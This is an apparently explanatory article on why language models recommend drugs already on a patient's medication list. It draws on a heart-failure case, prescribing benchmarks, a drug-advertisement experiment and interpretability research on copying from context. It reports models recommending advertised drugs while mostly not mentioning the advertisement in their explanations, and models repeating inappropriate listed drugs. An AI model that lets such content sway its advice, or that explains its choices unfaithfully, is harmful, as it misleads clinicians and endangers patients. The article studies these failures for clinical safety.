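# Why language models recommend drugs already listed in a patient's record, and what this means for clinical safety

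## What does it mean for a model to copy a drug from the record?

A large language model (LLM) copies a drug from the record when it recommends the drug because the patient's record lists it, even though the clinical facts do not support it. This error is hard to spot because people with long-term illnesses usually need the same drugs from month to month, so a sound recommendation also repeats much of the record.

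An LLM is a neural network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. To get treatment advice, a clinician or a piece of software puts the record and a question into the prompt, the text the model receives. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many recent models first write out reasoning in the same way. Each choice depends on the words in the prompt and on patterns learned in training, which include a good deal of pharmacology. A drug name in the prompt has no built-in label that separates "he has been taking this" from "he should take this", so that distinction has to come from the surrounding words and from training.

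The medication list, the part of the record that matters most here, contains the drugs a patient is recorded as taking now or in the past. It can mix current prescriptions with finished courses and drugs that a doctor stopped but nobody deleted, and real lists often contain errors. An entry typically gives the drug's name, dose and frequency, but may omit the reason for taking it. Some records have no ready-made list. In *RxEval*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a prescribing test from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified hospital records from Boston. They used an LLM, GPT-5-Chat, to extract each patient's home medications from free-text notes, and instructed it to keep only what the notes documented as true before admission. Any extraction mistake would look like every other entry to the next model.

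Medication recommendation is the task of naming the drugs a patient should receive, given their record. In the older form of the task, the model receives diagnosis and procedure codes and predicts the classes of all the drugs doctors prescribed during a hospital stay. Chen and colleagues instead ask about single prescribing decisions. Their prompt contains the patient's history, allergies and home medications, followed by a timeline of laboratory results, scans, procedures and earlier drug orders. The model must pick the right drugs, with dose and route, from a set that includes five wrong options.

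This choice of task affects how often a model can be right by repeating drugs from the record. In the whole-stay version, a home drug counts as a correct answer if the ward doctors continued it. Chen and colleagues left routine and continued orders out of their questions, and found that the sets of drugs ordered at different moments of one stay barely overlap. The average Jaccard score, which is the number of drugs two lists share divided by the number of different drugs across both, was 0.054. This probably understates how much of a patient's treatment stays the same, because a drug that is already running may need no new order. Both versions also treat what the doctors ordered as the right answer, even when the doctors were wrong.

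### A man with diabetes and new heart failure

Suppose a 68-year-old man with type 2 diabetes has become breathless. A scan shows that his ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, is 35%. The European Society of Cardiology's new guideline, which ESC (2026) announced in August, classes anything under 50% as reduced, so he has heart failure with reduced ejection fraction. He is stable and living at home. His eGFR, an estimate of kidney function from a blood test, is 70 mL/min/1.73 m², and he has no allergies or other conditions that limit the choice of drugs. His medication list contains metformin and pioglitazone for diabetes and ibuprofen for a painful knee, all entered before his heart failure was diagnosed.

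Metformin should stay on his list. For people with type 2 diabetes and heart failure, *Initial medicines* (2026), from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), recommends modified-release metformin with an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that makes the kidneys pass glucose into the urine. He may therefore need a different formulation of metformin. NICE's full guideline, *Type 2 diabetes in adults* (2026), rules out metformin for people with chronic kidney disease and an eGFR below 30. His eGFR is 70, well above that limit, but if it were 25, metformin would have to come off the list.

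Met-HeFT, a Danish trial, assigned 940 people with heart failure and reduced ejection fraction to metformin or placebo and followed them for an average of 3.7 years. Death, worsening heart failure, a heart attack or a stroke occurred in 25.1% of the metformin group and 23.4% of the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to ESC's *No significant evidence for protection against cardiovascular outcomes with metformin in heart failure* (2026). The investigators concluded that metformin did no harm and lowered glucose, but gave the heart no extra protection. Only about 10% of participants had type 2 diabetes, so the results apply less directly to this man than the trial's size suggests. He would also need to be reassessed if he became acutely ill. *Cardiovascular diseases and heart failure in diabetes* (2026), a German-language guide, warns that in acute, unstable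 heart failure doctors must consider the risk of lactic acidosis, a rare and dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

Pioglitazone should be stopped. NICE gives it as an example of a drug that people with heart failure must not take, and the German-language guide rules it out at every level of severity. The drug makes the body retain fluid, which can worsen heart failure. *Pharmacologic pitfalls in heart failure* (Abdin, Bauersachs and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-month trial that compared it with glyburide, another diabetes drug, in people with diabetes and an ejection fraction of 40% or less. In the pioglitazone group, 13% died of cardiovascular causes or needed hospital or emergency care for heart failure, compared with 8% in the glyburide group.

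He should stop taking ibuprofen too. Ibuprofen and other non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) make the body retain salt and water, and they weaken the effect of diuretics and some of the heart drugs he is about to start. Abdin and colleagues cite observational research in which patients who filled one NSAID prescription after a heart failure diagnosis had nearly ten times the risk of relapse. Such research cannot fully separate the drug's effect from the reasons people took it, but the American Heart Association (AHA) also advises doctors to avoid or withdraw NSAIDs whenever possible in patients like him. Abdin and colleagues suggest paracetamol or an NSAID applied to the skin for his knee.

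He also needs several new starts, which are drugs that the doctor prescribes now and that were not on the medication list. For reduced ejection fraction, NICE's *Chronic heart failure*, last updated in September 2025, recommends an ACE inhibitor, a beta-blocker, a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist (MRA) and an SGLT2 inhibitor. The new European guideline recommends the same core treatment, with some alternatives to the ACE inhibitor, according to epocrates' *ESC Congress 2026* (2026), a summary for clinicians. The SGLT2 inhibitor treats both of his conditions. If his ejection fraction were preserved, NICE would ask doctors only to consider an MRA and an SGLT2 inhibitor.

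Stopping pioglitazone may let his glucose rise. If it does, NICE's *Further medication* (2026) recommends adding a drug from another class, the DPP-4 inhibitors. The choice within that class matters because Abdin and colleagues advise against one of them, saxagliptin, in heart failure.

Suppose a model recommends continuing metformin and pioglitazone for diabetes, continuing ibuprofen for knee pain, and starting ramipril and bisoprolol for heart failure. Ramipril is an ACE inhibitor and bisoprolol a beta-blocker, so both new drugs are good choices.

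| Drug | On his list? | Guideline verdict | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | Yes | Continue | Continue |
| Pioglitazone | Yes | Stop | Continue |
| Ibuprofen | Yes | Stop | Continue |
| ACE inhibitor | No | Start | Start |
| Beta-blocker | No | Start | Start |
| MRA | No | Start | Missing |
| SGLT2 inhibitor | No | Start | Missing |

The answer looks competent because it gives a true reason for each drug. Pioglitazone does lower glucose, and ibuprofen does ease a sore knee. A hurried reader would notice the problem only by remembering that both drugs can worsen heart failure.

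### Continuation, copying and anchoring

Copying means recommending a drug because it appears in the record, when the clinical facts do not support it. If the model recommends pioglitazone and ibuprofen because they were on the man's list, it has copied them. Continuing a drug means recommending it because it is still the right treatment, as when a model keeps metformin because the man has diabetes, adequate kidney function and stable heart failure.

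Copying is one form of anchoring, the broader error of giving too much weight to information already supplied. A model can also anchor without repeating a drug. It might replace ibuprofen with diclofenac, which is another NSAID and no better for his heart. It might leave out the SGLT2 inhibitor because the list already has two diabetes drugs, so the diabetes seems adequately treated. Counting repeated drug names would not detect either mistake.

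The count would also mislead in the other direction, because repeating a drug is often right. A year later, the same man might have the four heart drugs on his list, feel well, and have a higher ejection fraction. According to epocrates, the European guideline advises continuing treatment even when symptoms disappear or the ejection fraction improves markedly. The committee for NICE's diabetes guideline had seen patients whose medicines were stopped and never restarted, and it now asks for written rules on what to do with each drug during illness. A model that avoided recommending listed drugs would add to that problem.

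The definitions therefore depend on why the model named the drug, which can't be determined from the answer alone. In the metformin example, one model might recommend the drug because of the patient's diabetes, eGFR of 70 and stable heart failure. Another might recommend it because the word was in the prompt, and would have done so just as readily at an eGFR of 25. For this patient, both write "continue metformin". Asking for an explanation is of limited help, since the model also generates the explanation by predicting text, and a sentence about adequate kidney function is easy to predict after the word "metformin".

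The second model's metformin recommendation is neither copying as defined above, because the drug is right, nor continuation, because the model did not choose it for being right. The metformin does not harm this patient, but the same tendency to repeat listed drugs also leads the model to keep the pioglitazone.

Wrong repeats are ambiguous too. A model could recommend pioglitazone because it never learned that the drug is dangerous in heart failure, or because it missed the diagnosis in a long record. In either case, it might have recommended pioglitazone even without the list. Chen and colleagues found similar failures when they tested 16 LLMs. The strongest, Gemini-3.1-Pro, selected exactly the right set of drugs in 46.10% of questions. In the cases they examined, models either overlooked information plainly stated in the prompt or failed to draw the clinical conclusion from it. To call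 a wrong repeat copying, an evaluator needs evidence that the list caused it. A counterfactual test, which runs the same case twice with one detail changed, can provide that evidence.

Ordinary error counts do not show whether a model copied a drug from the record. In the autumn of 2023 Chase, Most and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, gave four models seven intensive-care cases, each with the patient's home and current medications, and asked for an updated list. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude-2 and Llama-2-70b, all long since superseded. Seven specialist pharmacists judged every drug in the answers and would have continued between 54.6% and 67.3% of them, depending on the model. One of their objections was that a drug had no indication, meaning the patient had no medical reason to receive it. They recorded this objection 68 times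 for GPT-4 and 104 times for Llama-2-70b. A model could make this error by copying an outdated list or by adding a needless drug of its own, and Chase and colleagues did not measure how many of the rejected drugs came from the lists. Their "continuation rate" is the share of the model's drugs that the pharmacists would keep, which differs from continuation as defined here.

### Errors that resemble copying

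Copying is different from invention. A model invents when it names a drug that does not exist, or claims that the man already takes furosemide when his record does not mention it. Software can catch much of this by checking each drug name against a pharmacy database and each claim about current treatment against the record. Pioglitazone passes both checks because it is a real drug and he takes it, so a safeguard against invention does not protect against copying.

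Copying also differs from what researchers call sycophancy, the tendency to go along with an opinion someone has expressed. An example is a model that recommends pioglitazone because the doctor wrote in the prompt, "I would like to keep him on pioglitazone". A medication list expresses no opinion about today's decision. It only records earlier decisions, which a doctor may have made before anyone knew about the heart failure. If the prompt contains both the list and the doctor's remark, the answer alone will not show whether it came from copying, sycophancy or both.

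A model that anchors on a first diagnosis relies on a different part of the record. Suppose a note from last month lists a chest infection as the cause of the man's breathlessness. A model that keeps to this diagnosis after seeing the heart scan might prescribe clarithromycin, an antibiotic. That would be a poor choice, since Abdin and colleagues advise avoiding it in heart failure. But the model would be starting a new drug rather than copying one, because clarithromycin was never on his list.

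## How strongly do listed drugs shape what models recommend?

Models predict doctors' prescriptions less accurately when researchers remove a patient's earlier drugs from the input. In the most direct test, the list of home drugs mattered more than any other part of the clinical notes. It remains unknown how much of this reliance is copying, because the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from ablations, which remove one part of the input and measure how far accuracy falls. The rest comes from an experiment that showed a model drug names in advertisements rather than in medication lists.

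### Removing the list from the prompt

Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges*. They fine-tuned (further trained) LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, on MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. The data cover 14,207 stays by 6,226 patients. The resulting model, LAMO, reads a patient's details and the name of one candidate drug, answers yes or no on whether to prescribe it, and repeats this for each of 151 candidates. The researchers compared the drugs that got a yes with those the doctors had prescribed during the stay, an average of 22.93 per patient.

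LAMO's prompt could include drugs from the patient's past in two places. The first was the list of medications on admission, which had about ten drug names on average, without doses. GPT-3.5 had extracted this list from the discharge summary, along with the history of the present illness, the past medical history and the allergies. The second was the record of the patient's previous hospital stay, if there was one, which covered diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions.

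With all of this in the prompt, LAMO reached an F1 score of 0.6294, compared with 0.5794 for the best of the older systems designed for this task. F1 combines precision, the share of recommended drugs that the doctors had prescribed, with recall, the share of prescribed drugs that the model recommended. An F1 of 1 means perfect agreement. LAMO's Jaccard score was 0.4701.

Zhao and colleagues then found that accuracy fell when they removed the previous stay from the input, and fell sharply when they removed the notes. When they removed the four note components one at a time, removing the medications on admission caused the largest drop, followed by the history of the present illness. Removing the past medical history or the allergies made little difference.

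Zhao and colleagues removed the four components only during testing, from a model that had been trained with them. Some of the drop may therefore come from the unfamiliar gap in the prompt, and a model trained without the drug list might have learned to get more from the rest of the record. The list also came from a discharge summary, which includes the drugs the patient went home with, and these are close to the answers the model has to predict. They used GPT-3.5 to extract the discharge drugs separately and keep them out of the input, but any that remained would make the list look more informative than a real admission list.

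The researchers wrote two prompts for the models they did not fine-tune, such as GPT-4. One included the previous hospital stay and the other left it out. They do not report separate scores for the two versions. The comparison could not have isolated the effect of the medication list anyway, because even the prompt without the previous stay contained the medications on admission.

### Why the list helps

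To find out why the list mattered, Zhao and colleagues looked at the drugs that the model never got right without the notes and data from the previous stay. Many were psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants. The researchers' explanation is that the diagnoses for a hospital stay often leave out long-standing conditions, especially mental illnesses such as depression and bipolar disorder, but the drugs a patient takes at home reveal them.

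One of their sample prompts makes this plausible. It describes a 66-year-old woman with ovarian cancer, whose other diagnoses include high blood pressure, an underactive thyroid, dehydration and acute kidney injury. Her medications on admission are lisinopril, Effexor, Levoxyl, tamoxifen and Fosamax. Effexor is a brand of venlafaxine, an antidepressant, but the prompt doesn't mention depression. Without the medication list, a model would have little basis for recommending venlafaxine. The list suggests that she has a condition the drug treats, but not which one, since doctors also use it for hot flushes, a common side effect of tamoxifen.

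Her list also contains lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor for her blood pressure. Doctors usually pause ACE inhibitors when a patient is dehydrated and has an acute kidney injury. A careful model would use the list to keep the venlafaxine but would flag the lisinopril, while a model that copied the list would keep all five drugs. Both would do worse without the list because they would omit the venlafaxine.

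The ablation shows that LAMO depends on the list, but not that it copies from it. Removing the list takes away clues about the patient's conditions, evidence of which drugs she tolerates, and drug names the model could repeat. The score does not show which of these losses lowered it. Copying can also raise the score, because home drugs that the doctors continued count as correct answers.

LAMO's format also makes it easy to learn the shortcut of answering yes whenever the candidate drug is on the list. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether LAMO used this shortcut, but one of their results would be consistent with it. For several psychiatric drugs, removing only the medications on admission hurt performance more than removing the notes altogether. They attribute this to noise in the remaining text, but LAMO may also have learned to treat a drug's absence from the list as a reason to answer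 no.

### Models that recommend almost everything

Zhao and colleagues tested general and medical LLMs, without fine-tuning them, on the same yes-or-no questions. Most of these models output "yes" far too often.

| Model | Drugs recommended per patient | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 85.83 | 0.8249 | 0.2347 |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023 version) | 54.46 | 0.5916 | 0.2650 |
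| LLaMA-3-8B | 150.94 | 0.9994 | 0.1664 |
| MedAlpaca-13B | 139.01 | 0.9230 | 0.1746 |
| LAMO | 23.66 | 0.6485 | 0.6372 |

GPT-4 recommended almost four times as many drugs as the doctors had prescribed, and repeating drugs from the patient's record cannot account for this. Patients had about 10 drugs on their home lists and received about 23 during a stay. Even if GPT-4 had recommended every drug on the home list and every drug from a previous stay, more than 50 of its recommendations would have come from neither.

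The wording of the question probably inflated the count. The prompt asked whether each drug was "effective and safe for the patient", and many drugs are safe for patients who do not need them. It also asked about one drug at a time, without showing the model the drugs it had already recommended. The 2023 version of GPT-4 could match drugs to diseases fairly well. In a separate test, it correctly identified whether a drug treats a disease or is contraindicated (meaning that people with the disease should not take it) 91% of the time.

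LLaMA-3-8B approved practically all 151 candidates, so it must have approved nearly every listed drug among them. But the list can hardly have influenced those answers, because the model also approved nearly every unlisted drug. In the knowledge test, it described 88% of the contraindicated drugs as treatments, so many of its wrong approvals of listed drugs probably came from gaps in its medical knowledge.

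A model can thus add too many drugs and repeat ones already in the record in the same answer. The figures in the table do not come from a counterfactual test, so they cannot show how much the list influenced the answers. They also come from models that companies replaced long ago.

### Later tests with and without earlier drugs

A more recent ablation kept the patients the same and changed only whether the model saw drugs from their previous admissions. *ARMED* (Chung, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The system searches MIMIC-IV for patients with similar diagnoses, summarises their prescriptions and asks the model to choose drug classes for the current patient. For the latest admissions of 167 patients, F1 was 0.4387 without the patients' own earlier drugs and 0.4783 with them.

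That gain is modest, perhaps partly because the system could still draw on similar patients' prescriptions when the patient's own history was missing. Chung and colleagues also tried a filter that discards earlier visits unrelated to the current admission. It removed only 6 visits and kept 342, and F1 barely changed, to 0.4792. The visits it kept shared an average of 6.62 drug classes with the prescriptions the model was trying to predict, compared with 1.00 for those it removed. So for most of these patients, the old drugs were a useful guide to the new prescription.

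In *PACE-RAG*, Huh, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a system performs if it only copies the drug list from the patient's previous visit. They tested this baseline on outpatient notes from people with Parkinson's disease at a Korean hospital and on admissions from MIMIC-IV. They report F1 scores as percentages, so 80% corresponds to 0.80 on the scale used above.

| Method | F1, Parkinson's disease | F1, MIMIC-IV |
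|---|---|---|
| Copy the previous list | 80.06% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.96% | 24.73% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.12% | 32.24% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.12% | 37.19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.84% | 39.17% |
| PACE-RAG | 80.84% | 47.22% |

Copying the previous drug list beat all four plain LLMs on both sets of records. Parkinson's treatment changes slowly, and on average 83% of the drugs on the previous list were also in the new prescription. PACE-RAG, which looks up similar patients and checks its own first draft, beat the copied list by less than one percentage point on the Parkinson's records. A high score on patients like these is therefore poor evidence that a model based its recommendations on their current condition.

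The plain models did not just copy the previous list, since that would have given them the baseline's score, and they scored lower. They changed the list in ways the doctors did not. Each model may still have copied some drugs it should have dropped, but F1 does not measure how many.

PACE-RAG relies on earlier drugs by design. Its instructions tell the model to keep existing treatment by default, to add a drug only on strong evidence from similar cases, and to remove one only when the record documents a reason, such as a side effect. Chung and colleagues ran PACE-RAG on their own sample of 1,000 MIMIC-IV admissions. It scored 0.5269 for patients with an earlier admission and 0.0716 for patients without one. The two groups contained different admissions, so the gap could partly reflect harder cases. But ARMED scored 0.5462 and 0.4508 on the same groups, which suggests that difficulty explains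 only a small part of the gap. The instructions around a model may affect its reliance on old drugs as much as the model itself does.

Almost all of this evidence comes from one hospital in Boston. The main study of discharge prescriptions in China does not add to it, because it did not compare inputs with and without earlier drugs. *MediRec* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used 5,894 visit records from a large Chinese hospital and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to name the drugs each patient should go home with. It compared ways of training and rewarding the model, and the best version had an F1 of 0.5813. The records have no separate medication list, so past treatment reaches the model through the narrative notes.

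In a sample answer from Li and colleagues, the model recommends metformin for a 68-year-old man with type 2 diabetes. It gives two reasons: metformin had controlled his glucose acceptably until his dose was reduced, and guidelines recommend the drug. Both are good reasons, and only a comparison with a second run that left out the sentence about his earlier metformin could have shown whether his past treatment affected the choice.

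### What drug advertisements do to the answer

An experiment published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026 gives stronger evidence that a drug's appearance in the prompt can change the recommendation. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York gave 33 physician-written cases to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They presented each case either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). The patient's details and the treatment options stayed the same, which makes this a counterfactual test.

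Models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advertisement and 35% without it, a net increase of about one response in eight. The analysis covered 258,559 responses, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result.

The average combines results that differ widely between companies. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), a physician's French-language account of the paper, reports results for the models' February 2026 versions. The increase was more than 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. Three Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, showed no clear effect. All three companies have since released newer models, which may respond differently.

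In four combinations of model and case, the share of answers recommending the advertised drug rose from 0% to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin for heart failure. Dapagliflozin is an SGLT2 inhibitor, the class missing from the model's answer for the 68-year-old man with heart failure. An advertisement might have improved that answer, though for a reason unrelated to his medical needs.

Shryock reports that advertisements mostly shifted the choice among acceptable options. They did not clearly increase recommendations for plainly suboptimal drugs or for supplements without good evidence. A doctor checking the answer against a guideline would therefore often find nothing wrong.

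The models' explanations did not reliably reveal the advertisement's influence. In free-text responses, models mentioned the advertisement only 29.9% of the time. The rate ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Jeannot. Yet answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% in other answers.

This is good evidence about advertisements, but it applies only partly to medication lists. An advertisement contains no information about the patient, so a model should give it no weight when choosing a treatment, and a shift towards the advertised drug is a sign of undue influence. A drug on a medication list is usually one that a doctor chose for this patient and that the patient has taken. A good model should often be more willing to recommend it for that reason, so a shift towards a listed drug may be a sound decision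 to continue treatment.

Unlike a list, an advertisement also promotes the drug it names. The repeated claims suggest that persuasion contributed to the effect. Mere mention may also have contributed through contextual entrainment, the rise in a token's probability after it has appeared in the prompt. But in the main experiment the models chose from four named drugs, so the prompt included the advertised drug even without the advertisement. The advertisement added both another mention and favourable claims, so a comparison with no advertisement cannot separate their effects.

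It is hard to predict whether a medication list would have a larger or smaller effect than the advertisement. The advertisement was labeled as paid for, while a medication list has no such warning and has the authority of the medical record. But a list usually names many drugs, so no single one stands out as much as the advertised product.

The weak effect on inferior drugs is only partly reassuring. If medication lists worked the same way, models would stick to listed drugs mainly when several treatments were acceptable, and would still reject clearly bad ones. But when a listed drug is a bad choice, it is often bad only for that particular patient. To reject pioglitazone, for example, a model has to connect it with the man's heart failure.

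### The copying rate

The copying rate is the share of inappropriate listed drugs that a model recommends because they are listed. No study appears to have measured it in 2026 models, but several recent papers measure something close to it.

*Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (2026) introduces a prescribing system called EviDrug and scores it separately on drugs already in the patient's record and on new drugs. Most studies combine the two, so a system can make up for missing new drugs by repeating old ones. Separate scores prevent this, but they are F1 scores, which mix drugs the system wrongly kept with drugs it wrongly dropped. Only the wrongly kept drugs could be the result of copying.

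Another approach changes a fact about the patient. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) presents pairs of cases that differ in one detail, such as age or kidney function, which determines whether a safety rule applies. A model that gives the same answer to both cases has failed to account for the change. For example, an evaluator could ask about metformin for a patient with an eGFR of 70, then ask again with an eGFR of 25. This test can show that a model overlooked the kidney result. To show that the medication list caused the mistake, the evaluator would also have to remove the drug from the list.

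*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) has the closest design, though it examines a different question: how models estimate a patient's risk of needing a ventilator as new information arrives. In one part, Qwen3-8B assessed 4,580 snapshots of patients' conditions, both with and without its previous assessment in the prompt, so the researchers could count how often the earlier assessment made the new estimate worse. The same method would yield a copying rate if the prompt contained a medication list instead of an earlier assessment, and if clinicians had first judged which listed drugs each patient should stop.

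## Why does a word in the prompt become more likely in the answer?

A word in the prompt becomes more likely in the answer because parts of the network carry information about earlier words to the position where the model picks its next token. Some of these parts raise the score of the word they carry, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Researchers have measured this effect in many models and can switch off much of it. The evidence comes from interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations. Nearly all of that research uses short, non-medical text, so its relevance to prescribing is an inference.

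### From a listed drug to a probability

Software first splits the prompt into tokens. A common short word is usually one token, while a drug name often takes several. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, the small open model from 2024 used in most of the experiments below, has 32 layers and about 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

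Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the current token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the vector at that position. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each layer. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately and supplies many of the associations learned in training, such as the link between Germany and Berlin.

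After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The closer the match, the higher that token's raw score, called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a model is advising on the 68-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. It has written "To lower his glucose, prescribe" and only two drugs can come next, each a single token. Dapagliflozin, the better choice, has a logit of 2.0, and pioglitazone, which is on his list, has 1.5. Since *e*^2.0 is 7.39 and *e*^1.5 is 4.48, dapagliflozin gets 7.39 / 11.87, or 62%, and pioglitazone gets 38%. If the name's appearance on the list adds 1.0 to pioglitazone's logit and dapagliflozin's stays the same, the split reverses, with 62% for pioglitazone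 and 38% for dapagliflozin.

These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any pair of tokens. Adding 1.0 to a token's logit multiplies its odds relative to its rival by 2.7. When the two logits are close, this can change which token is more likely. If dapagliflozin had led by 5.0 instead of 0.5, the same addition to its rival's logit would have lowered dapagliflozin's probability only from 99.3% to 98.2%.

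When a model writes a real drug name, the choice between candidates is mostly settled at the first token that differs between them. Once the model has written the first part of "pioglitazone", few other endings make sense.

### Heads that repeat a sequence

In one well-studied kind of copying, a repeated token acts as the cue. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads that continue a sequence the model has already seen. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises B's logit. This works even for random strings, so it doesn't depend on phrases memorised in training.

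Medical records contain many such cues. If a record contains the line "Diabetes: pioglitazone 30 mg" and the model uses the same headings in its answer, an induction head could make pioglitazone more likely as soon as the model writes "Diabetes:". The same ability helps the model copy a drug's name and dose correctly, so removing it would make that copying less accurate. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) disabled a small number of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%.

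Copying can also work on whole words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attention heads in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some heads copy one token at a time, while "concept" heads attend to the end of a word and carry its meaning. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it had previously repeated exactly. Disabling concept heads impaired translation and synonym matching but left verbatim copying intact.

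Feucht and colleagues did not test drug names, but if brand and generic names behave like synonyms, a concept head could help turn "Effexor" on a medication list into "venlafaxine" in the answer. A program that looked only for repeated spellings would miss this kind of copying.

### Contextual entrainment

A word can also gain probability without any cue. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named this effect contextual entrainment. They took simple facts, put a short piece of text before each question, and compared the model's scores for the next token with and without that text. For a question about the colour of a mango's flesh, where the correct answer is "orange", the four types of context looked like this:

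| Type of context | What it contains | Distracting token |
|---|---|---|
| Related | A statement that bananas are white inside | white |
| Irrelevant | A statement that Canada's capital is Ottawa | Ottawa |
| Random | The single word "Promotion" | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | A false statement that bananas are green inside | green |

The distracting token became more likely, even when it was a random word, in all five models: GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions. These tokens typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, which the context could raise 10- to 100-fold. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so meaning influences the size of the effect but is not required for it.

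Context could also help a model answer correctly, even when it did not contain the answer. Llama-3.1-8B was given an unfinished sentence about which language people speak in Argentina, ending in "the language of", and favoured "love" and "football" as completions. When a sentence about Russian in Russia came first, it favoured "Spanish". The added sentence showed that the answer should be a language. A medication list could similarly show that the answer should be a drug name.

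Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They attached an on-off switch to every head in Llama-3.1-8B and trained the switches to widen the correct token's lead over the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. This is an ablation of the model, whereas the ablations in the previous section removed parts of its input. Across 15 kinds of fact, the search selected between 30 and 110 heads, or roughly 3% to 10% of the total. For capital cities it selected 36, with these average results on questions held back from the search:

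| Condition | Correct token's logit | Distracting token's logit | Gap | Distracting token's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads on, no context | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 | 1,757 |
| All heads on, with context | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 | 38 |
| 36 heads off, no context | 19.49 | 7.87 | 11.62 | 1,707 |
| 36 heads off, with context | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 | 1,290 |

With all heads on, the context cut the correct token's lead over the distracting token by about 3 logits, which multiplied the distracting token's odds relative to the correct token by about 21. With the 36 heads turned off, the context hardly raised the distracting token's logit. Turning them off lowered scores on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by at most about 3 percentage points.

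The correct capital nevertheless ranked first in every condition, because Llama-3.1-8B gives it such a high probability that even a 21-fold change in the odds did not displace it. Entrainment matters most when no answer is much more likely than the others, which is probably more common in prescribing than in geography. That would fit the drug advertisement experiment, in which models mostly switched between acceptable options.

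### Larger models and whole sentences

Niu and colleagues saw no clear difference between their smaller and larger models. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) made a wider comparison of seven Cerebras-GPT models, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that size had opposite effects for different kinds of context. The table shows how much the context raised the distracting token's logit. The net figures subtract any change in the correct token's logit.

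| Context | Rise, 111M | Rise, 13B | Net rise, 111M | Net rise, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 9.69 | 2.30 | 6.50 | 1.07 |
| Related true statement | 7.06 | 3.90 | 5.71 | 0.55 |
| Irrelevant true statement | 3.02 | 4.61 | 2.97 | 4.44 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 | 0.73 | 2.18 |

The larger models were better at resisting false and related statements but worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. The distracting token's logit rose in the same pattern in a second model family, Pythia. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that copying from context and filtering by meaning both get stronger as models get larger, but that filtering only works on text relevant to the question.

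The 1.0 rise assumed in the two-drug example is close to the net rise of 1.07 in the table, while a net rise of 0.55 would lower dapagliflozin from 62% to 49%. An outdated list entry shares features with both of the first two rows, since it is relevant to the question and suggests a wrong answer. But the table's figures are averages for facts such as capitals, from models that were small even when released.

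In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), Liu and Chu measured the probability of whole sentences because people usually read whole answers. In 26 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, a sentence in the prompt became more likely to reappear as the answer, even if it was false. This effect was generally weaker in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, the average rise in log-probability per token fell from 3.91 in the smallest model to 3.35 in the largest, or from roughly a 50-fold to a 28-fold rise in probability per token. For false factual statements, however, the effect grew slightly with size, whereas Kukreja and colleagues found a fourfold fall for single tokens. The results may differ because Liu and Chu measured how readily a model repeats an entire sentence.

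Six of the models also answered freely. Their average accuracy on factual questions was 74.1% without context, 55.9% after a true statement about something else, and 46.5% after a false statement about the subject of the question. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.4% to 22.4% after false statements. Its instruction-trained version, which is closer to what a clinician would use, fell from 79.2% to 55.3%. Across the three model families, instruction training reduced the average drop in accuracy by 40% to 70%.

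### Do the same heads copy everything?

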